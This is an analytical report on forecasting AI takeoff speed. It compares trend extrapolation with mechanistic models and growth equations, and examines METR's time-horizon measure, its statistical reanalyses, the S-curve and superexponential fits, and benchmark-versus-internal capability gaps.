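# Capability Trends, Mechanistic Models and Boundary Conditions in Forecasts of Fast AI Takeoff

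## Takeoff speed, growth curves and boundary conditions

Takeoff is the rise of artificial intelligence (AI) systems from one level of ability to a much higher one, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. The underlying idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself intellectual work. That machine could then design a better one still, in a loop that leads to what Good called an intelligence explosion. Part of this loop is already happening. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, lists cases in which AI found better training algorithms or wrote code for new AI systems.

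Forecasters estimate takeoff speed in two main ways. Some extend a measured curve, often the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Others model the inputs to AI research, including AI's own contribution, and estimate how fast progress should follow. Extending a curve is quicker and requires fewer guesses. But the curve doesn't include computing power, experiments, human judgment or the time each round of improvement takes, so it may not be enough to support a claim about takeoff speed.

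### Takeoff from where to where

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the classic definition of takeoff as the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at virtually every cognitive task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic measure instead, under which takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards.

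Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, chose an earlier starting point and estimated how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. The best guess was a median of three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. Davidson guessed that going from artificial general intelligence (AGI, here AI that performs practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) to superintelligence would take less than a year. The estimates also depend on which tasks are counted. If the percentages refer to tasks in software and hardware research rather than the whole economy, the median time from 20% to 100% rises to five years, because research is probably easier to automate and AI therefore passes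 the 20% mark there sooner.

Davidson concedes that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5% might reflect a few isolated successes such as automated driving, while at 50% AI could already be transforming the world. Even specialists can lose track of this choice. Sarma and colleagues at one point describe Davidson's three-year figure as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, but it refers to a different period.

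Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague and proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft would make per calendar year once AI had automated all their intellectual work. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries follow in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop has to include both software and physical production, and the same transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the dangers of AI expect no takeoff at all, with research speeding up only somewhat or continuing at the old pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses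 a similar measure and argues that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade.

These measures can give different results for the same events. In Cotra's fast scenario, physical technology barely improves during the software explosion, so takeoff would occur earlier by Bostrom's definition than by Cotra's. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish takeoff, the growth of capabilities, from diffusion, their spread through the economy. A laboratory could have a fast takeoff while the economy outside hardly changed. A forecast of "fast takeoff by 2030" is therefore testable only when it specifies the two levels.

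### Computing power and better algorithms

Much of the evidence about AI progress concerns computing power, or compute. AI companies use training compute to produce models and experiment compute to test research ideas, most of which never reach a finished product. They use inference compute to run trained models, either for customers or for their own research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, warns that a shortage of one kind is a different problem from a shortage of another. Tadepalli's model covers only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and leaves open whether a lack of training or experiment compute would stop an intelligence explosion.

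Algorithmic progress is the other main source of improvement. Better training methods let a company reach the same performance with less computation. Forecasters often merge the two into effective compute, the amount of raw computation that would have given the same result with the old algorithms. Davidson writes it as a product:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

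FLOP stands for floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. "Software" means the efficiency of the algorithms. If one operation with 2025 methods achieves what ten did with 2020 methods, software has improved tenfold. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that, in early 2025, training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year and the computation needed for a given performance was falling about threefold a year. Effective training compute, the product of the two gains, was therefore growing more than tenfold a year. The AI company Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, added perhaps another factor of three. Because scale and algorithms complement each other in training, a thousandfold gain in one alone may not have the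 same effect as a thousandfold gain from both combined. Tadepalli uses "effective compute" differently, to mean the amount of research labour that a stock of chips can supply, measured in human researchers. This report uses the term in Davidson's sense.

### Extending a trend and modelling its causes

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it, without modelling what produces it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extrapolates two trends. The cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the amount of hardware for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together these would let the population of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows less than 5% a year. If the trends last until AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort will then grow enormously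 faster than it ever has. This conclusion depends heavily on the trends lasting that long, and the calculation gives no reason why they should.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a more extreme example in *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), extrapolating the growth of AI revenue until it makes up most of the world's output. The group calls this somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. A fitted exponential has no term for levelling off, so the date of the plateau has to be estimated separately.

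A mechanistic model derives progress from its inputs and from equations that link them. The *Takeoff Forecast* in AI 2027, a scenario that members of the same group published in 2025, is a simple example. It lists milestones in AI's ability to do AI research, then estimates how long human researchers alone would need to close each gap between milestones and how much AI at each milestone speeds up research. It then simulates how much calendar time each gap takes as the speedup rises from one milestone's value to the next. For example, a gap that would take humans ten years would close in six months if AI made research 20 times as fast throughout. Because the forecast gives each estimate separately, readers who doubt the result can identify which estimate they think is wrong.

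Many of the numbers in mechanistic models are guesses. Sarma and colleagues praise compute-based models for forcing their makers to state assumptions, but find them extremely sensitive to uncertain parameters. Extrapolation rests on observed data, and forecasters can check several independent trends against one another. The two methods also overlap. A model that derives AI progress from compute still needs a forecast of compute, and this often comes from extending a trend. The model then extrapolates compute instead of AI progress, and the causes of growth in compute may be easier to examine.

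### Three growth equations

The difficulty with extending a curve shows up already in very simple mathematics. Let A stand for the capability of AI on some scale, and dA/dt for the rate at which it grows. If A grows in proportion to its present size, then

dA/dt = kA

and A grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time that depends on k. Growth in the real world eventually runs into something. The standard way to include a ceiling, K, is the logistic equation:

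dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is far below K the bracket is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches K the bracket shrinks to nothing and the curve flattens into an S. Feedback can also push the other way. If more capable AI speeds up research more than proportionally, then

dA/dt = kA^p, with p greater than 1

This growth is hyperbolic, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Setting p to 1 gives exponential growth.

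If a capability starts at 1 and initially doubles every six months, k is about 1.39 a year in all three equations. This example uses a logistic ceiling of 1,000 and a hyperbolic exponent of 1.1.

| Years | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Hyperbolic, p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.99 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 15.8 | 25.7 |
| 3 | 64 | 60 | 216 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 506 | about 135,000 |

After one year the logistic is 0.3% below the exponential and the hyperbola is 11% above it. These differences are much smaller than the error in real measurements of AI ability. After five years the hyperbola is more than 130 times as high as the exponential, and at about 7.2 years it becomes infinite. This happens even though the feedback is mild. The hyperbola's growth rate is proportional to A^0.1, so capability has to double ten times before the growth rate doubles.

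The same curves give different takeoff speeds. The exponential takes 2.8 years to go from level 10 to level 500, the logistic 3.3 and the hyperbola 1.9. If the upper level is raised to 2,000, the exponential takes 3.8 years, the hyperbola takes 2.4, and the logistic never reaches that level.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats hyperbolic growth equations, which reach infinity at a finite date, as descriptions that hold only over a limited range. A hyperbola may fit a long stretch of progress better than an exponential does, but stop fitting before that date. The paper also notes that the shape of a curve depends partly on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when plotted as the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

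### What an equation needs before it gives one future

The equation dA/dt = kA describes a family of curves. Picking out one requires the value of A at some moment, usually the start, which is called the initial condition. A boundary condition, strictly speaking, fixes a solution at the edges of the region it covers. For example, calculating the temperature along a metal rod requires knowing what happens at its two ends. The numbers k, p and K are parameters, which are part of the equation itself, not initial or boundary conditions. If progress also depends on an outside quantity such as the supply of chips, the path of that quantity over time is another input.

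In arguments about AI forecasts, "boundary condition" is used more loosely than in mathematics, to mean any limit or input path that a growth equation needs before it yields a single future. This usage is convenient but can mislead, because an exponential with a starting value and a growth rate k already yields a single future. However, anyone who extends that exponential also assumes, usually without saying so, that no ceiling is near and that whatever kept k constant in the past will continue to do so.

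*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the transition from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The pace of progress equals research productivity, which rises tenfold over the transition, multiplied by the square root of the compute used for research. Compute doubles every six months, and half of it goes to making models more capable. Under these assumptions the transition takes 18 months, with the first half of the capability scale taking about 15. Gan chose the constants to reproduce the 18 months in an AI Futures Project scenario, so the figure is an illustration, not an estimate. The equation can still show how much the result depends on compute. Solving it again with compute fixed at its starting level gives about 32 months, and solving it with compute growing as before but only a quarter of it going to capability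 research gives about 22.

Some of the limits that could slow a takeoff restrict inputs such as chips, electricity, money and skilled staff. More spending can often ease these limits, though not immediately. Other limits arise within the research process. Testing an idea may require a large experiment, so a million AI researchers without compute for their experiments might achieve little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute at four AI companies and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Another limit is the time it takes to get from an AI system to the improved system it helps to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time and considers it very unlikely to shrink to zero. If each generation improves AI by a fixed percentage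 and takes some minimum time, growth eventually becomes exponential, possibly at a very high rate.

The same study also lists several final ceilings, including the physical limits of silicon chips, the best that any neural network could do with a given amount of compute, and the information missing from the available training data. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things. These ceilings determine where an explosion ends, but they may have little effect on how fast it passes the levels people worry about. In the worked example, going from level 10 to level 100 takes less than a month longer with a ceiling of 1,000 than with no ceiling. The fact that no exponential lasts for ever is therefore weak evidence that takeoff will be slow. Limits on inputs and on research can slow growth much earlier.

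### The inference in four premises

Someone who argues from a capability curve to a fast takeoff reasons roughly that ability has been growing at a certain rate, that the curve will reach a critical level on a certain date, and that AI will get from there to a far higher level within a short time. The argument rests on four premises.

1. The curve tracks an ability that matters for AI research.
2. The shape of the curve holds beyond the data.
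3. The inputs behind the curve keep growing, or cease to matter.
4. Feedback from AI to research is strong and quick enough to produce the claimed speed.

A capability curve can rise steeply without being relevant to takeoff speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that even an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean only that an AI performs the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability, and that it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Inferring faster research from such a curve therefore requires connecting those tasks to the work that limits the pace of research.

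The worked example shows why it is hard to tell the shape of a curve from its early part. The same problem occurs with real data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), an exponential and an S-curve gave similar projections until about July 2026 and diverged only after that. More data will rule out some curves, but they cannot settle whether growth explodes, because that depends on how the rate of progress responds to capability at all higher levels, including those nobody has measured.

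A chart of capability against time does not show inputs, so the condition on them is easy to overlook. If capability grew exponentially while training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, that trend is evidence about a world in which compute grows at that rate. If compute growth slows, capability growth should slow too, unless something else makes up the difference. Believers in a fast takeoff often answer that AI itself will do so. Tadepalli defines a software-driven intelligence explosion in these terms, as acceleration that sustains itself with compute and human labour both fixed. This reply is coherent, but it defends the premise about inputs by relying more heavily on the premise about feedback.

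The argument needs more feedback to establish a faster takeoff. If capability doubles every six months, a thousandfold gain takes five years, and forecasting that gain requires no acceleration beyond any already in the trend. The same gain in one year would require capability to double about every five weeks on average, which is faster than any extension of the old exponential. Growth would have to accelerate, and the forecaster would have to explain why. If one of the argument's premises fails, a fast takeoff may still happen, and a mechanistic model might predict it from estimates of research inputs and returns, but the forecaster could no longer infer it from the growth curve.

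## What the time-horizon curve measures and which shapes fit it

Many forecasts of fast takeoff start from METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Whether the curve tracks an ability that matters for AI research, and whether its shape will last, depends a good deal on how METR arrives at each point.

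### How METR builds a time horizon

METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the result, so people and AI systems can attempt it under the same conditions.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a human. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times paid professionals with about five years of relevant experience and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. These people have about as little context as a freelancer or a new employee would, so someone who already knew the project would usually finish sooner. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation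 and validity of AI time horizons*.

An AI system then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and the scoring program records each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR assumes that success becomes steadily less likely as tasks get longer, and fits a logistic curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in a research note on its modelling choices. It simplifies to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

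where t is the time the task takes a human. METR chooses h and β separately for each AI so that the curve matches its results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter.

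OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had first measured horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. These imply a β of about 0.8. On the resulting curve, GPT-5 completes about two-thirds of one-hour tasks and about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work alone. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. A 50% horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on average across tasks of that length, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across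 26 AIs. When an AI attempted a task repeatedly, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while the standard model predicted about 60%. Factors other than length must therefore explain much of how hard a task is for a particular AI.

### Doubling times and error ranges

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon of the best available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period, close to the earlier figure. The doubling time was 131 days from 2023 onwards, with an error range of 107 to 161, and 89 days from 2024 onwards.

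Part of this acceleration comes from the change in tasks. With the old task collection, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new collection lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

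The table shows some of the re-estimated horizons and the later result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The range for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
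| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The upper end of the range for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end. At a doubling time of 131 days, that is nearly 16 months of progress. The range is this wide mainly because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, METR has human times for five of those, and no task exceeds 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

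Near that limit, small decisions about the analysis have large effects. In a research note, METR tested several of these decisions on Opus 4.6. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, largely because it did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the horizon by about 30%, although any reduction from nothing to 60% is plausible. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours even though this improved the model's record, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to account for failures on easy tasks. Most of the reasonable alternatives that METR tested give shorter 50% horizons for recent models, although nearly all stay within the published ranges.

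The growth rate is much less uncertain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, although an error that grows with task length would change it. Such an error may exist if the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

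A forecaster still has to choose which past period to extrapolate from. Going from 12 hours to a working month, about 170 hours, takes 3.8 doublings. Starting in February 2026, that would take about 25 months at the doubling time for the whole period, 16 months at the rate since 2023 and 11 months at the rate since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) describes the data as two exponentials, with horizons growing about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards. It attributes the faster growth to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and predicts that growth will slow again once this training uses a sizeable share of compute.

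METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An exponential trend on tasks that a program can mark is therefore good evidence about the parts of AI research that can be checked automatically, but much poorer evidence about the parts that require judgment.

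### Whether every doubling means the same

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. The standard method assumes that these steps are also equal increases in difficulty for an AI, because it models difficulty as rising linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data without that assumption.

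Two new models were compared with the better of METR's two logistic versions, the one in which every AI has the same β. Model 1 replaces the straight line with a flexible curve that can only rise and is the same for all the AIs. Model 2 draws on item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In Model 2, a task's difficulty depends on its length, the family of similar tasks it belongs to and its own peculiarities. The model also accounts for the tendency of one AI's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way.

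To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. Both new models did better than the old one on all 12 accuracy measures, although for most individual AIs the difference was too small to be sure of. The improvement came mainly from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

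In Nguyen and Fithian's models, task difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so an AI that could do a typical 2-minute task needed only a little more ability to do a typical 30-minute one. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the revised horizons for GPT-4-era AIs fall outside METR's error ranges. The revisions change the earlier part of the curve more than the recent part, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Neither their models nor METR's use release dates to estimate horizons, so the trend isn't built into the method.

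The same flat stretch is more worrying for forecasts that extend the curve to tasks lasting months or years. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing guarantees a straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty beyond the 30 hours covered by the current tasks. If difficulty flattened out again after a day, a small gain in ability could raise the horizon from one day to one month. If difficulty rose more steeply, the horizon could stall while AI kept improving. Forecasts that treat a one-month horizon as the threshold for automating AI research therefore rely on a part of the relationship that nobody has measured.

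Nguyen and Fithian also list five conditions for a time horizon to be a valid measure of capability. The tasks should represent real work, a single number for ability and a single number for difficulty should describe the results well, and human time should mean the same thing across tasks. Human time should also predict how hard tasks are for AI, and equal steps in human time should correspond to equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian assume the first three conditions and test the last two. They find that human time predicts difficulty well over METR's software tasks as a whole, but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes. METR found only a weak connection between human time and difficulty for AI on tasks that involved understanding video. Whether the curve tracks an ability relevant to AI research depends mostly on whether the tasks represent real work, which the statistics can't settle.

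### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second curve, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, also uses item response theory, but it combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each AI. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can use far more evidence because it doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans, but that its points have no everyday meaning.

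The shape of the curve depends on the scale, as it does with Elo ratings in chess. A forecaster can look for a bend in the curve, but can't call the growth exponential without first converting it to units such as hours of human work.

Nguyen and Fithian's results lend some support to converting index scores into horizons, and help to explain why forecasters feel able to do this for models that METR hasn't tested. When they estimated abilities directly from METR's tasks and rescaled them, the result was almost identical to METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996). They suggest that METR may inadvertently be estimating a general ability on its tasks more than a length of time. However, the match holds for one collection of software tasks, and there are few reliable horizons beyond about 16 hours to check the conversion against.

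### The S-curve

METR fits an exponential to its time horizons because, on data up to March 2025, an exponential fit far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also rejects a logistic curve because it sees no sign of growth slowing. It warns that small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when a logistic is fitted only to the early part of the curve.

The February 2026 paper *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits an S-curve anyway, using the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. An S-curve has an inflection point, after which each month adds less than the month before. Kwa and colleagues had reported that an S-curve fitted to their data put this point far in the future. The 2026 paper puts it at 6 June 2025. This disagreement illustrates METR's warning.

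The S-curve fits the horizons closely, with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison gives the S-curve an advantage, as the paper acknowledges. METR's exponential minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. The S-curve minimises errors in the horizon itself, so a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, as for a model with a horizon of nearly three hours. The early models therefore barely affect the fit. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable parameter, and the paper evaluated each curve on the same data it had used to fit it.

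The paper doesn't give the height of the plateau, but it can be estimated roughly from the inflection point, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. The best models released around June 2025 had horizons of between one and a half and two hours on METR's old tasks, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. The simple S-curve failed within months of its last data point, when Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that ceiling in November 2025. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the error range is above the ceiling.

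A more elaborate version splits a model's capability into two parts. Base ability comes from the size of the model and its training data. Reasoning comes from training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The two parts multiply:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The model fits separate S-curves to base ability and reasoning. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The error is 204, which is worse than the single S-curve's but better than that of METR's exponential. On this account, reasoning kept total ability rising as base ability levelled off, and progress will flatten unless another breakthrough sustains it.

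The paper supports this picture with a theorem. If capability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points, it grows exponentially at first, then at a falling rate as one component after another levels off, and finally stops growing. The growth rate can't rise in this simplified form, but METR's doubling times have become shorter, so the theorem alone doesn't describe the data. In the fitted model, growth can speed up for a while because reasoning enters partway through as a new factor.

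Later measurements are evidence against the predicted plateau, though they are stronger evidence against the single S-curve. The two-part model should roughly match METR's seven-month doubling until about July 2026, when the two curves diverge. At that rate, the time horizon would have grown from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to about seven hours by the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The actual estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, although its wide error range includes seven. METR's November update then found exponential growth continuing on some kinds of task, several months after the flattening should have begun.

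The reasoning behind the two-part model deserves more weight than its dates. If the exponential comes from a series of technologies, each with its own limit, then extending it assumes that new ones will keep arriving before the old ones level off. They have so far, but the chart alone gives no reason to expect that to continue.

### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

The timelines model published with AI 2027 instead allows for faster-than-exponential growth. It estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods extended METR's 80% horizon, starting at 15 minutes in early 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and about the same to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time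 than the one before. In both cases, they added a further speedup from AI's contribution to research.

Leaving that further speedup aside, n doublings on the superexponential curve take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

As n increases, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months, when the horizon becomes infinite. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't affect that date.

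On the superexponential, the starting horizon also has surprisingly little effect on earlier dates. Going from 15 minutes to a working month takes about 42 months on the exponential and 28 on the superexponential. If AI in early 2025 had been 60 times worse, with a horizon of 15 seconds, the exponential would reach a working month about 27 months later, and the superexponential less than eight months later.

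A pseudonymous computational physicist centred a long 2025 critique of the model on the argument that the curve's form largely determines the forecast. One reader of the code had set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. The original model treated the 10% reduction as certain, though few other numbers in it mattered as much. The critic also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's data. They fit the past data about equally well, but by 2030 one had an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

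The forecasters expected acceleration partly because long tasks may need few skills that shorter ones don't. They guessed that going from a one-week time horizon to a one-year horizon might be half as hard as going from one hour to one week. They also pointed to the faster growth since 2024. The physicist replied that AI learns from examples, which are much scarcer for year-long projects than for short ones, and that the recent growth could be a one-time shift to a faster exponential.

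Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, accepted several of the criticisms and published a revision that allowed the 10% figure to vary. In his preferred method, the revision made the median date for a superhuman coder about two years later, moving it to 2030. It kept the central idea of superexponential growth, with about a 90% chance that such growth eventually begins, usually after a delay. The forecasters mainly replied that they had never relied chiefly on the simple extrapolation. Their preferred method follows the horizon only part of the way, then adds separate estimates for the time AI needs to master large codebases, work without clear feedback and close other gaps between benchmarks and real programming, so the shape of the curve matters less. The critic answered that these estimates are guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, and that nobody can check them against data.

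The objection succeeds against the simple extrapolation, which gave an early date because the forecasters assumed an accelerating curve that METR's data did little to favour over its rivals. The assumption could still be true. Doubling times got shorter after 2023, which fits a superexponential but also fits a single step to a faster exponential. Only the superexponential predicts that doubling times will keep shrinking, and testing this requires accurate horizons of days and weeks, where METR's measurements are weakest. The choice of curve still matters in the same group's later AI Futures Model. When one user switched off the shrinking of successive doublings, the forecast arrival of an automated coder moved later, to 2042.

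### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 OpenAI began to publish data on how AI performs in the company's own research. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours. On that evidence, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own work was probably a few hours at most.

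The comparison looks much worse for AI at 80% reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon for Google's. Naam takes the Google horizon from the company's published description of its Gemini 4 Argon model. These ratios compare each company's models with benchmark estimates for the same models. If the benchmark figure is instead that of the best AI from any company on 1 September 2026, an estimated 26.7 hours, the ratios rise to 133 and 177, which implies 80% horizons of only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Naam concludes that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate current capabilities and future growth.

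The two sides of these ratios measure different things. Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, in a range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable. Switching from matched models to the best model available is enough to make the ratio about four times as large.

METR and OpenAI also base their hours on different people. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's figures concern tasks that its own researchers would otherwise do. A job that takes a newcomer six hours and an insider two would count as six hours on METR's scale and two at OpenAI. This inflates the ratio even if the AI performs identically in both settings.

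Reliability of 80% is also a demanding standard for messy work, because some delegated tasks may be impossible or too badly described for anyone to complete. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible and GPT-5 otherwise followed its original curve, its 80% horizon would drop from 25 minutes to less than 5, while its 50% horizon would drop only from 137 minutes to 88. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share of impossible tasks, but even a modest share could explain much of the gap at 80%.

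Other differences make the gap more credible. METR's scoring programs accept work that a real project would reject. METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real change requests from open-source software projects. The AI passed the projects' automated tests 38% of the time, but when METR examined 15 of its attempts by hand, none was ready to use without further work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) reports that more than half of OpenAI's successes on tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. METR's rules require the AI to work alone, so under those rules OpenAI's internal horizons might be even shorter than Naam's figures imply.

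METR's own account of the measure contains the best reply to Naam. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, and that horizons across all valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels. A 33-fold gap is well within that range. The gap shows that forecasters can't read a benchmark horizon as the length of a research task that AI can do, but it doesn't show that the growth rate is wrong. If the gap stayed constant, the horizon for work inside OpenAI would trail the benchmark horizon by about five doublings, or around 22 months at the growth rate since 2023.

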